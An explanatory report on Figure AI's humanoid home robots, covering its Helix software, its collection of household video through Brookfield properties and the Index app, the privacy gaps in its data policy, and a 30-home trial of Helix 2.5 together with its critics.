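# Figure AI's home robots and its collection of household data

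## What is Figure building for the home, and when does it say it will be ready?

Figure AI is a robotics company in San Jose, California, that develops humanoid robots, which are roughly the shape and size of a person, walk on two legs and have two hands. Brett Adcock founded it in 2022, after co-founding the recruitment marketplace Vettery and the air-taxi maker Archer Aviation. The company started with factory work. The carmaker BMW became its first customer in 2024, and Figure 02, the company's second model, handled parts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* reports that investors put more than $1 billion into the company in September 2025, at a valuation of $39 billion. Adcock's larger aim is a robot in every home, which is more ambitious than most of his rivals' plans. Many of them think home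 robots are still years away, according to TIME (2025). The Texan firm Apptronik, for instance, is starting with industrial customers and leaving households for later.

### Why a home is harder than a factory

At Spartanburg the robot picked up car parts and placed them onto fixtures. In such a job, the parts, fixtures and floor plan change little between shifts, and most industrial robots work apart from people. Homes, by contrast, differ in layout, and people move things around in them all day. Thomas Kern, an editor at the technology site nextpit, says a household robot has to cope with untidy kitchens, narrow corridors, changing light and curious pets, among other things.

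Soft objects are particularly difficult because a crumpled towel almost never has the same shape twice. When TIME visited in August 2025, two Figure 02 robots were folding towels and dropping them into baskets. More often than not, the towel caught on the basket's edge and the robot froze until an engineer crumpled the towel again and restarted the sequence.

When Figure first announced its AI, *Helix*, it wrote that teaching a robot one new behaviour took either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. A factory can justify that effort for a single job repeated all year, but a household has hundreds of small jobs, each involving different objects. A useful home robot must therefore handle things that were not in its training, which roboticists call zero-shot performance. In Figure's 2026 home trials, the term refers to new homes and new objects, but not new kinds of task.

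### The robot

Figure unveiled its third robot, Figure 03, on 9 October 2025 and designed it with homes in mind. Figure gives no height or weight on the launch page, but says the robot has 9% less mass than Figure 02 and takes up less space. It is about the size of an adult. TIME put its height at 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 metres), while the research firm Sacra lists 5 feet 8 inches (1.73 metres) and 61 kilograms, with a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second and a maximum load of 20 kilograms.

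Many of the changes from Figure 02 are to the cameras and hands. The cameras have twice the frame rate, a quarter of the delay and a 60% wider field of view. Each palm now has its own camera, because a robot reaching into a cupboard blocks the view from its head. Figure developed its own pressure sensor for the fingertips after finding that the ones on the market did not survive real use. The sensor registers a force of 3 grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip, and is meant to detect when an object starts to slip, before it falls.

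Figure 03 recharges by stepping onto a stand that wirelessly delivers 2 kilowatts to coils in its feet. Sacra puts the battery's capacity at 2.3 kilowatt-hours, enough to run for five hours, so a full charge should take a little over an hour. The robot can also upload data wirelessly at up to 10 gigabits a second. The company wants the fleet to send back terabytes of recordings for further training.

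Figure builds the robots at its own factory, BotQ. According to the launch page, the first production line can make up to 12,000 robots a year, and Figure aims to build 100,000 in total over four years. By the end of April 2026, the factory had reached a pace of one robot an hour, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026). At that pace, running around the clock, it would have built about 4,500 robots by early November. Actual output has been much lower. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported in November that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03.

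Still, training the software is probably a bigger obstacle to getting the robot into homes than manufacturing is. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) quotes Adcock as saying that the constraint is data and computing power, which are both used in that training.

### How Helix turns a command into movement

That software, Helix, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and natural-language instructions into robot movements. The original version, from February 2025, consists of two networks because those with broad knowledge of objects and language are large and slow, while those fast enough to control a robot's joints in real time can usually perform only a narrow set of tasks.

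Figure calls the slow network System 2. It has 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It began as an openly available model that had already been pretrained (given a first, broad round of training) on material from the internet. Seven to nine times a second, it takes in a camera image, the position of the robot's wrists and fingers, and the instruction. It condenses what matters for the task into a list of numbers called a latent vector.

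The fast network, System 1, is far smaller, at 80 million parameters. It combines the most recent vector with new camera images and outputs target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. It sends more than twenty of these commands for every update from the slow network. Both networks run on processors inside the robot.

To train them, Figure collected about 500 hours of teleoperation, in which people control the robot from a distance. Another AI model then labeled each recorded clip with the instruction that would have led to its movements. Figure trained the two networks together on these pairs of instructions and movements, so that an error in a predicted movement led to corrections in both. Figure reported that the robots could then pick up thousands of household items that were not in the training data. When told to pick up "the desert item", a robot chose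 a toy cactus. The announcement did not include a success rate.

The original Helix controlled only the upper body. Walking and handling objects at the same time is harder than either alone, because lifting something shifts the robot's balance and each step changes what it can reach. Engineers have usually dealt with this by having the robot walk, stop, steady itself, reach, grasp and then walk again. In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described a different approach. The fast network now receives data from the palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joints as well as the head cameras, and it sets targets for every joint in the body, including the legs.

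Beneath it, Figure added a balance layer, System 0, which converts those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. It is a small network, with 10 million parameters, and replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Figure trained it entirely in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, adapted to the robot's joints. Figure ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their conditions at random so that the learned movements would carry over to real robots.

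Suppose someone tells the robot to put the cup in the dishwasher. The slow network receives the words and an image of the kitchen, with the cup on the counter and the dishwasher closed. It outputs a sequence of vectors, one for each stage of the job, but does not plan footsteps or joint angles. Figure describes such stages in phrases like "Walk to the dishwasher and open it".

When the sequence reaches the cup, the fast network moves the arm and shapes the fingers. The closing hand soon hides the cup from the head cameras, and the palm camera then supplies the view. If the fingertip sensors detect a slip, the fast network can tighten the grip without waiting for a new vector. The outstretched arm and the weight of the cup pull the robot forward, so the balance layer makes small corrections through the legs and torso, five for each new set of targets. The robot must also detect when a stage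 is over. In the original Helix, the fast network continuously estimated how much of the task was complete, which made it easier to chain behaviours together.

In Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02, a four-minute video, a robot unloads a dishwasher, puts the dishes away, reloads the machine and starts it, in 61 separate actions and without human help. When its hands are full, it closes a drawer with its hip and lifts the dishwasher door with its foot. This was a clear advance on the previous autumn, when Figure 03 launched. Perrigo (2025) reported in *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry* that Figure 03 could then load a dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help if the robot dropped something.

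A company's video is weak evidence of reliability, though. Hans Peter Brondmo, a former vice president at Google's Everyday Robot project, told TIME that the lesson of robotics is "to never trust a YouTube video". Figure did not report how many attempts the dishwasher run took, or whether the robot had trained in that kitchen.

Adcock wants to fix the remaining failures with more data. Some of it is specific to a single task. He told TIME that Helix had learned to fold towels from just 80 hours of video. For broader pretraining, Figure wants egocentric video, which is filmed from the point of view of the person doing the task. It has been gathering this at scale since September 2025 through Project Go-Big, and since August 2026 through Index, an app that pays people to film their chores. Helix 2.5, the version that followed, is the one Figure tested in unfamiliar homes in September 2026.

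### Adcock's dates

Adcock gave his first firm date in February 2025, just after the release of Helix, when he announced on X that alpha tests (early trials of an unfinished product) would begin in households that year. The robot was to be Figure 02, according to heise online's *Figure AI*. The Decoder reported that this brought the plan forward by two years, a change Adcock credited to Helix. He did not claim that a finished product was close. On a podcast later in 2025, he said useful work in the home was "single-digit years away", according to OODA Loop's *Figure AI founder Brett Adcock says there will soon be as many*.

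By October, Figure had a more ambitious goal and a new target date. Adcock told TIME that he wanted the robot to do most things in a home, autonomously and all day. "We're not there yet," he said. "We think we can get there in 2026." A select group of Figure's partners would test Figure 03 before then. A roadmap in Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot* also scheduled alpha testing in homes for 2026, with a small number of robots.

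In May 2026, Adcock told the interviewer Molly O'Shea that Figure would be selling home robots "in the near term" and that a household could lease a Figure 03 for about $600 a month (*Figure CEO Says Humanoid Robots Could Soon Enter Homes*, 2026).

Adcock's most recent estimate, on the Moonshots podcast in November 2026, was more conditional. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he hoped that a robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months (by about May 2027), perhaps sooner, but stressed that he could not promise it. The earlier goal was all-day work in 2026. Consumer sales would come only after Figure had shown the robot to be safe and reliable, and he gave no date for them. A lease was more likely than a purchase. It is unclear which robot customers would get. Koetsier reports that Figure has finished designing a successor, Figure 04, which Adcock compares to the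 first iPhone.

Figure's household tests of 2025 took place only in a very limited form, as far as the public record shows. Adcock told TIME in October that he was testing a Figure 03 in his own home, under what he called "hardcore babysitting". The test can't have been running for long, since Figure had completed the robot only in late September. Figure does not appear to have announced any trial with outside families that year, or published results from one. A closely watched robot in the chief executive's house might generously be called an alpha test, but most people would have expected more from the February announcement.

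The September 2026 trials took place in real houses, but the robots did not live with residents. Adcock (2026) wrote that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area for the trials. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any paying household has a Figure robot. Most of the robots appear to have stayed with the company, since Adcock said in November that "well over a thousand" were on its campus, within weeks of the 1,000th Figure 03. Figure may have placed some in the homes of staff or partners without announcing it.

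There is some reason to check Adcock's descriptions of current deployments as well as his forecasts. In February 2025 he wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesman told Fortune (2025) that a single Figure robot was working at the plant at any given time, outside production hours. BMW later told TIME that several robots had worked ten-hour days on the live production line from April 2025, so Adcock had described a later deployment as if it were already under way.

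Figure's rival 1X has gone further commercially by taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, with a refundable $200 deposit, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Sacra's *Figure's Home-Data Strategy* says deliveries were due to start in 2026, but neither source reports that a customer has received a NEO.

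## How does Figure collect video from homes, and what are the privacy risks?

People had put vast amounts of text and images on the internet before anyone trained an AI on them, but they hadn't recorded the movements involved in housework on a similar scale. In *Project Go-Big*, the September 2025 post that announced its collection programme, Figure wrote that there was no "YouTube for robot behaviors". Online videos of chores exist, but many show the person from across the room and cut out the dull parts, which a robot also has to learn.

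Teleoperation data suits a robot much better because it includes the robot's own movements, but it is slow to collect. Each hour of data takes an hour of an operator's time and an hour of a robot's. Figure's alternative is egocentric video from cameras that people wear. The company argues that a humanoid can learn directly from recordings of people because it sees and moves much as a person does. Figure reported that Helix had learned to walk through cluttered rooms from such video alone.

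### Filming in Brookfield's properties

Figure's first large partner was Brookfield, a Toronto-based investment firm that manages more than $1 trillion of assets. In September 2025, Brookfield agreed to let Figure film in its properties and invested in Figure's funding round, according to The Robot Report's *Figure AI partners with Brookfield to develop humanoid pre-training dataset* (2025). Figure said Brookfield's portfolio included over 100,000 residential units, 500 million square feet of offices and 160 million square feet of logistics space, and that filming had already begun. The companies also planned to explore building data centres and, over time, using Figure's robots in Brookfield's buildings.

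Brookfield has 100,000 homes in its portfolio, but Figure has not said how many of them it has filmed in. Some reports confuse the two numbers. Sacra, for example, writes that the partnership gives Figure access to video from 100,000 homes.

Figure has said little about the people in the videos either. It wrote that it collected the footage "passively as people do behaviors in real Brookfield homes". That could mean tenants who wore a camera while doing their own chores, or paid workers in empty apartments. Figure does hire people to produce training data. Its advert for a *Helix Data Creator* offered $30 an hour for six months of full-time work in Los Angeles, wearing sensors to guide robots through human-like motions. But the advert does not mention Brookfield, and neither announcement of the partnership explains who wore the cameras, whether tenants lived in the apartments or what anyone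 agreed to.

A camera in an occupied apartment records a family's belongings and possibly the family, a much greater privacy risk than filming a hired worker in an empty apartment, where almost nobody else is exposed. Tenants may also find it hard to refuse a request from their landlord, which owns part of the company that wants the video.

### Index

Figure also tried buying video. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, vendors could not deliver enough or meet the company's standards for variety and quality. Around April 2026, Figure quietly released its own app. On 25 August, it renamed the app Index and launched it publicly on Google Play and the App Store.

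Figure pays people, whom it calls Creators, to record video for Index. They choose a task, film themselves doing it and upload the video. Koetsier reports in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet* that they often use body cameras and sensors. Tasks include making beds, folding laundry, cleaning cat litter, changing oil and clearing restaurant tables.

By the public launch, Figure reported 264,000 downloads across 108 countries and more than 44,000 weekly users. Creators had uploaded over 16 million videos, and Figure had paid them $15 million. They were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, which is nearly seven hours a week for each active user. Figure describes the daily total as 4.9 years of human work, which assumes people work 24 hours a day. With 40-hour weeks, it is closer to 21 years.

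At that rate, Index takes in 500 hours of video in about 17 minutes, as many hours as the teleoperation data used to train the first Helix. An hour of human video isn't equivalent to an hour of teleoperation, because it doesn't record the commands a robot would need to make the same movements.

The pay is harder to judge because Figure has not published its rates, the average length of a video or the share of uploads it pays for. Dividing $15 million by 16 million uploads gives about 94 cents per upload. At $10 per hour of video, a day's uploads would cost $432,000 and the $15 million would run out in five weeks, but the app had been running for four months. Either Figure paid much less than $10 per uploaded hour, or uploads had grown very quickly just before the launch.

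Uploads then go through five stages of processing:

1. **Filtering:** Automated filters check the technical and visual quality of each video, and whether its content is useful.
2. **Fraud review:** Human analysts look at samples from individual users for deliberate attempts to get around the filters.
3. **Deduplication:** Software converts each segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar clips. It discards segments that are too close to video Figure has already accepted.
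4. **Rebalancing:** Figure sets quotas for different tasks and uses clusters of similar clips to keep the remaining video varied.
5. **Annotation:** Figure adds text captions at several levels, presumably describing both the whole chore and its steps.

Figure discards near-duplicates because another video of the same kitchen teaches a robot little. The Rundown's *Figure bets on up to 100,000 GPUs to scale its humanoid AI* cites research by Fanqi Lin and colleagues, who ran about 15,000 trials on robots. The robots kept improving as their training covered more environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same setting eventually helped very little. This also gives Figure a reason to film in as many homes as it can. The company counts 373 tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 environments per 1,000 hours of Index video, an average of about nine hours per environment.

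Figure has committed more than $1 billion to data and computing over the 12 months after the launch, but has not said how it will divide the money. It also wrote that it was on a path to "100x", but gave no date. Paying for a hundred times as many videos at the same average rate would cost $1.5 billion, not including computers. Separately, on 3 September 2026 Figure announced a deal with the British company Nscale for up to 100,000 Nvidia AI chips. The initial commitment is $3.5 billion, and the first chips are due in Texas in the second half of 2027.

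Other companies want the same kind of footage. Hadid (2026) reported in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* that men and women across India were earning money by recording their domestic work. Shao (2026) described in *In the Race for Robot Training Data* a start-up called Memories.ai, which recruits gig workers with cameras and whose customers include three frontier AI labs. Figure says Index is exclusive to it, so fewer companies should end up with each recording.

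### What Creators agree to

Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026) took effect on 21 January, about three months before the app's first release. In July, it was still the only version recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Figure does not appear to have replaced it since, or to have published separate terms for Index on its website. Creators may have to accept further terms inside the app, including a licence for Figure's use of their videos.

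The policy is general, but it covers "recordings of you and/or of your environment". Figure may use these to improve its services, including through research and product development, and it treats any use of its services as consent. This is probably acceptable to most Creators, who know when the camera is on and can put away letters and medicines before they start.

People have less control over their video once Figure has it. Figure sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps recordings, saying only that it will keep them for as long as its services or business purposes require. ConductAtlas points out that this could mean indefinitely. If another company buys Figure, or Figure goes bankrupt, the recordings may pass to a new owner.

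The policy is more restrictive about sharing. The only routine recipients of video that Figure lists are service providers, such as hosting companies. Figure says it does not sell personal data for targeted advertising, but it may give other companies data with identifying details removed. It may also disclose recordings to the police or other authorities to meet legal requirements.

Figure's policy lists 16 US states whose residents may have the right to have their data deleted. It has no section on people outside the United States, even though Index has contributors in 108 countries. Some of them have similar rights under their own laws, as people in the European Union do. Deleting a video also would not remove what Helix had already learned from it, and Figure doesn't explain what happens when a Creator asks for deletion after that training.

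### Housemates, children and guests

Other people in the home have much weaker protection. A Creator who films in a shared apartment may record a housemate walking past or a visitor at the kitchen table. These people may never have used Figure's services, so the policy's definition of consent does not cover them. Figure's launch post for Index has no rule about asking their permission and does not mention blurring faces. None of the five processing stages is described as removing personal details, and human analysts watch some videos during the fraud review. Figure may have safeguards it has not announced, but a housemate has no way of knowing whether it does.

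A guest without an account can ask Figure to delete a recording, but must first provide enough information for Figure to verify that they are the person in it. The policy gives contact and profile data as examples, which can help Figure find an account but not a face in someone else's video. Unless the guest knows who filmed them and when, Figure might have to search millions of videos.

The policy's section on children has a similar gap. Figure bars people under 18 from using its services and says it does not knowingly collect personal data from them. That would stop a teenager from signing up as a Creator, but a parent who films the laundry may easily record a toddler too. Figure could tell Creators to film only when children are out of the room, or automatically reject videos that show them, but it has not announced either measure.

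### Booking a Creator, and the dispute over Shift

Index users can also book a Creator to come to their home and help with chores. Figure doesn't state outright that Creators film these visits, but they very likely do, since the purpose of Index is to collect video. 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, says the workers record from a first-person view.

A customer who books through the app has at least chosen to use one of Figure's services and invited the worker in. But Figure has not published what it tells customers about filming, whether they can keep the camera out of a bedroom, or how they can have a video deleted. Anyone else who lives in the customer's home is in the same position as a Creator's housemates.

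A similar service caused a dispute in May 2026, three months before Index became public. Shift, an offshoot of the German company MicroAGI with no apparent connection to Figure, began offering free home cleaning in New York in exchange for video of the work. Its US general manager, Harry Kilberg, told Semafor there had been demand for "thousands and thousands of bookings" (*AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots*, 2026). MicroAGI anonymises the data, sells it to AI labs and keeps some for its own research. It already had a large data collection business. MicroAGI's website suggested that more than 10,000 people had earned over $5 million between them in a single quarter, according to *AI startup offers free home cleaning to train robots*.

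A writer for The Free Press who tried the service found that the cleaners recorded everything, and heard that they earned about $30 an hour. One cleaner said the writer's face would be blurred, but if the rest of the video were left unedited, it could still show the apartment's layout, valuables or an address on a parcel.

Critics worried about consent and later misuse of the footage. The OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the service as a hazard. The monitor uses "incident" only for actual harm, and nobody had reported any. The classification carries little weight by itself because an AI wrote the entry, which does not represent the OECD's official view. Kilberg said Shift was trying to "democratize the AI economy" by letting people clean a neighbour's apartment for free and still get paid. That is a reasonable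 argument for the pay, but it does not address the privacy concerns.

Shift's customers knew they were being recorded in exchange for the cleaning, and the company had given them some information about anonymisation. Figure has published less about its visits. However, Shift sells its recordings to outside buyers, while Figure collects video for its own robots. Figure does not appear to have responded publicly to privacy concerns about Index.

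### Filming at work

Figure also wants video from restaurants, factories, offices and logistics centres. It invites Creators to record themselves serving guests at a café or stocking shelves, and it offers to send Creators to businesses. These videos can show colleagues and customers, and sometimes confidential information on a screen or whiteboard. Figure has not said publicly whether a Creator needs the employer's permission, or whether a business must warn people who might appear in the videos.

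When an employer arranges the filming, its staff may not feel free to refuse. Figure's privacy policy may not help them much, because when Figure handles employees' data as a service provider to their employer, it directs them to whoever first collected the data, which would often be the employer. An employee who objected to a recording might therefore have to complain to the manager who asked for it.

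Koetsier raises the further problem that contributors are training the robots meant to replace them. A person filming at home may be glad to hand over the laundry, but a shelf stacker has more to lose, especially if the employer decided to film and Figure's payment for a few videos is small compared with a wage.

### Robots with cameras

A household robot would record far more than most Creators do. Creators decide when to film, but a robot needs its cameras whenever it is working, and Adcock ultimately wants it to work all day. Figure wants its robots to send back recordings, and a few months of these could show when a family is usually out, what medicines they take and who visits.

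The robot does not need to upload all this to work, because Helix runs on its onboard processors. Figure could keep the video in the home by default and ask owners before using any of it for training. Figure hasn't published a privacy policy specifically for home robots, so it is unclear whether owners will be able to refuse, whether staff will be able to look through the cameras, or how visitors will know the robot is recording.

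The existing policy covers video of a user's environment, so it would probably apply to a robot's recordings, as would its provisions on disclosure to the authorities and transfer to a new owner. Figure also reserves the right, where the law allows, to offer different prices or levels of service depending on the value of a customer's data. It has not announced such an offer for its robots, but if it leases them, as Adcock has suggested, it could charge less to households that share their video. Wealthier families could then pay to keep their recordings private, while others might agree to uploads because they could not afford the robot otherwise.

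## Can robots trained on human video do housework in homes they have never seen?

Figure collects household video on the assumption that a robot can learn a chore from recordings of people doing it. Learning this way is difficult. A video of someone folding a towel shows where their hands went, but it contains no motor commands and doesn't show how hard they pinched the cloth. Software can estimate finger positions from the video, though less accurately when the towel hides the fingers. Even a perfect estimate would need adapting, because a robot's arms and fingers differ from a person's in length, strength and range of movement.

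Some researchers have people record demonstrations with a hand-held device, whose movements are easier for a robot to copy than those of bare fingers. *RDT2*, a robot model presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, learned from more than 10,000 hours of such demonstrations. But every contributor needs the device, whereas Figure's method requires little more than a camera.

### Walking came first

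Figure's first evidence that the method could work came in September 2025, when it demonstrated walking that Helix had learned from human video alone. Figure gave the robot spoken requests such as "Walk to the kitchen table". From the words and the camera images, Helix produced a stream of velocity commands, which set how fast the robot should move forwards or sideways and how fast it should turn.

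Walking to a fridge is much easier to transfer from human video to a robot than grasping what is inside it. A worn camera moves with the person, so software can work out the person's speed and direction from the changing view. The robot needs this information to walk, and it can follow the same path even though its legs are different. Small errors are also less serious in walking. A robot that strays ten centimetres from its path will usually still reach the fridge, but a finger one centimetre off may miss the corner of a towel. Figure explained in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* that there is no single correct place to grasp a towel, and that a slight slip of one finger can make the cloth bunch up or fall.

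Figure's announcement showed that a robot could learn to navigate from human video, but not how reliably, because it included no success rate or number of attempts.

### Chores in familiar rooms

The robots still handled objects unreliably that autumn. In October 2025, TIME reported that a Figure 03 had dropped laundry during the magazine's visit. The Helix 02 demonstrations of 2026 were more impressive. After the dishwasher video in January, Figure showed the robot tidying a living room. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidied a bedroom in under two minutes, opening doors, hanging up clothes and putting away headphones.

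Figure trained its Helix 02 software on data recorded in the places where the robots would later work, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese report on the software's successor. Selling a robot trained this way to households would be impractical, because Figure would have to collect data and retrain the software for each new home.

### The trial in 30 homes

Figure intended Helix 2.5 to work in homes where the company had collected no training data. It rented 30 such homes and had its robots tidy toys, fold towels and make beds there. It published the results on 17 September 2026.

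Figure first pretrained a network on Index alone. It then trained a separate version for each of the three chores, including making beds, using data on that chore from places other than the test homes. 腾讯科技 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the Index data.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, describes how the company tried to keep the test fair. Figure set aside toys, towels and bedding for the trials. An AI model checked that none of them appeared in the task-specific data, and people reviewed the results. The check does not seem to have covered Index, so the pretraining videos could have included the same kind of towel. The robots used whatever beds, sofas and folding surfaces were in each home. Before each trial, staff scattered the toys, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the bedding.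 Figure used one fixed version of the software per chore in all 30 homes, and did not use results from the trials to choose it.

Figure gave no credit for partly finished chores. The robot had one minute per toy, three minutes per towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

For comparison, Figure ran the same trials with a network that had the same design and task-specific training but no pretraining. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind, which normally means the people scoring the trials did not know which network was in use.

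| Chore | Requirement for success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making beds | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

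Figure's text gives the overall success rate without Index as 9%, but 박 points out that the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. With Index, the robots succeeded nearly seven times as often, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's head of AI, said the robots succeeded at least once in every home, but that is a low bar because there were an average of 14 trials per home.

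The robots could recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot failed to grasp the last item on a living-room floor, changed its angle and tried again. It finished the room in about a minute and a half, with a person handing it the basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes, which is slow by human standards.

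Adcock also posted four hours of video from the homes, much more than companies usually release. The video can't include every trial at normal speed, because the 87 successful towel trials alone would last more than seven hours at five minutes each.

The trial is still much better evidence than a demonstration video, because Figure defined success strictly and published its failures. But Figure ran and scored the trial itself, and Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations. The homes may also have been easier than average. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial and its critics, says the homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. A family's house would have more clutter, and perhaps a toddler who takes toys back out of the basket.

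### How much of the improvement is due to Index?

Since the two networks differed only in their pretraining, Index almost certainly caused the improvement. But the network without Index began with random weights, so it had to learn both what a towel looks like and how to fold one from the task-specific data. Many kinds of pretraining might have helped it.

A more informative comparison would have used a network pretrained on other data, such as the internet images and text used to train the model that Helix 02 started from. Giving that network the same task-specific training and testing it in the same 30 homes would have shown whether video of people doing chores adds much to cheaper data. Figure does not appear to have published such a test.

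Physical Intelligence, a rival robotics company in San Francisco, made similar comparisons for π0.5, a model it released in April 2025, by training several versions that each lacked one part of the usual data. In tests close to the training conditions, the full model followed instructions 86% of the time. Removing web data made no difference, while removing an older collection of data from other kinds of robots lowered the rate to 74%. Removing recordings from stationary robots that the company had placed in many other homes lowered it the most, to 66%.

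The π0.5 comparison supports Figure's view that a robot benefits from data from many different homes. However, the recordings came from robots and contained the robots' own movements, so the comparison doesn't show that human video is a good substitute.

Figure compared Helix 2.5 with a version of Helix 02 that had trained for the same chores on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 had a similar success rate in homes it had not trained in, using half as much task-specific data. Halving the data for each chore would be a considerable saving for a company that wants to add hundreds of them.

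### Is 56% good enough?

Tony Zhao, chief executive of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation, the ability to cope with new situations, and pointed to the 183 failures. Zhao's company is a competitor, but he is right that a household would notice those failures.

If the robot has a 56% chance of succeeding at each chore and the outcomes are independent, it has about an 18% chance of completing three in a row (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56). Using the separate rates for toys, towels and beds gives 17%. The outcomes may not be independent, since a cramped or badly lit home might cause several failures and an easy one several successes. This would raise the chance of completing all three, but never above 40%, the success rate for toys. To have a 90% chance of finishing three independent chores, the robot would need to succeed at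 each about 97% of the time.

Figure's scoring makes the robots look worse in one respect. A living room with a single toy left on the floor counts as a failure, but many owners would be quite happy with it. If the robot had the same independent chance of success with each toy, a 40% success rate for about 14 toys would imply roughly 94% per toy. The equivalent for towels is 89%. However, the totals also count a trial that someone stopped for safety the same as one with a forgotten toy, though an owner would care much more about the safety problem.

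Sunday Robotics reported that its ACT-2 system succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts at folding clothes, or 99.1%, far above Figure's 62%. 极客公园 warns against comparing the two rates directly, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment and each of Figure's involved four towels. At 99.1% per item, Sunday's system would fold four in a row about 96% of the time. Sunday still appears well ahead on reliability, although differences in the items and surroundings could explain some of the gap.

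Nikolai Ensslen, co-founder of the robot-control company Synapticon, went further than Zhao. He praised Figure for publishing its success rate but said the numbers proved that imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, does not generalise. By his definition, a system generalises only if it works every time it is put in a new place.

That is too strict, because a robot that fails half the time in new and familiar homes alike has a problem with reliability rather than with new homes. The comparison with Helix 02 suggests that reliability may be Figure's main problem, since training on data from the test site did not produce a clearly better success rate. Helix 02 is an older system, though, so a more convincing test would compare Helix 2.5's performance in familiar and unfamiliar homes.

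### Will more video help?

To support its plan to collect more video, Figure reported a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and a model's performance. It pretrained four networks of the same size on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest set eight times the size of the smallest, then gave all four the same task-specific training. Figure measured how accurately each network predicted the robot's next action in recordings the network had not trained on.

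The error fell with each doubling of the data. Figure used the three smaller networks to forecast the error of the largest, and was off by 0.54% of the total change across the range. Such forecasts let a company estimate what a costly training run will achieve before paying for it.

But the law concerns prediction errors, and it is uncertain how these relate to finished chores. A small error may be harmless while an arm reaches towards a towel but ruin the attempt when the fingers close on its edge. Figure reported success rates with and without Index, but apparently not for the amounts of data in between, so it is impossible to tell whether doubling the data again would raise the success rate from 56% to 60% or to 80%. The experiment also covered only an eightfold increase in data, while Figure wants to expand Index a hundredfold. The trend may continue that far, as similar trends have in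 language models, but four measurements are weak evidence that it will.

### The missing sense of touch

In 2025, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, raised the more fundamental objection that video does not record touch, which people rely on when they use their hands. Someone pulling a duvet can feel the cloth begin to slip and tighten their grip before a camera would show any movement. If videos don't capture that information, collecting more videos will not supply it.

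The September trial is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Folding towels requires careful finger control, and pretraining on Index, which is largely video, raised the success rate from 9% to 62%. Video evidently contains a good deal of what a robot needs for this work, including where to grasp a towel and what a finished fold looks like.

If Helix 2.5 uses the fingertip sensors, as Figure's Helix 02 did, its task-specific training could still have supplied some of the information about touch that the videos lacked.

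The chores also required little control of grip, since squeezing a towel or pillow much too tightly doesn't damage it. Glasses, eggs and stiff jar lids would test Brooks's argument better. When Zhao asked why the Helix 02 demonstrations included only plastic dishes, Adcock posted a video of a robot handling glassware. A count of how many glasses the robot breaks in a hundred attempts would be more useful.

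### Musk's apple

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, doubts that such videos show real ability. In July 2026, he told investors that popular humanoid demonstrations were either scripted or remote-controlled, according to IT之家's *马斯克：当前网络爆红的人形机器人演示都是远程遥控或剧本* (2026). He made a similar claim at the TomorrowX summit on 18 November, saying that a robot that had learned to pick up an apple from a table might not find the apple if the table were moved.

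Adcock replied five days later with a 41-second video. In it, a Figure 03 picks up an apple and puts it back. A person then moves the table. When asked again, the robot walks to the table's new position and picks up the apple. Adcock said the robot was fully autonomous and had no training for that situation.

快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) points out that such a short clip cannot show that a robot would cope with every unfamiliar setting, and that outsiders cannot verify whether the robot acted autonomously. It is also unclear whether Adcock met the challenge Musk had in mind. Notebookcheck notes that Musk did not specify whether the robot would already be moving when someone shifted the table, which would be harder because the robot would have to correct itself mid-movement.

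The clip adds little to the evidence from the September trial, in which Figure's robots found scattered toys in dozens of unfamiliar rooms. A machine replaying fixed movements could not have done that. Remote control is harder for outsiders to rule out, but if people had been controlling the robots, Figure would have had to misreport the whole trial, including its 183 failures. Musk's general suspicion of demonstrations is reasonable, and it applies equally to the Optimus demonstration he has promised.

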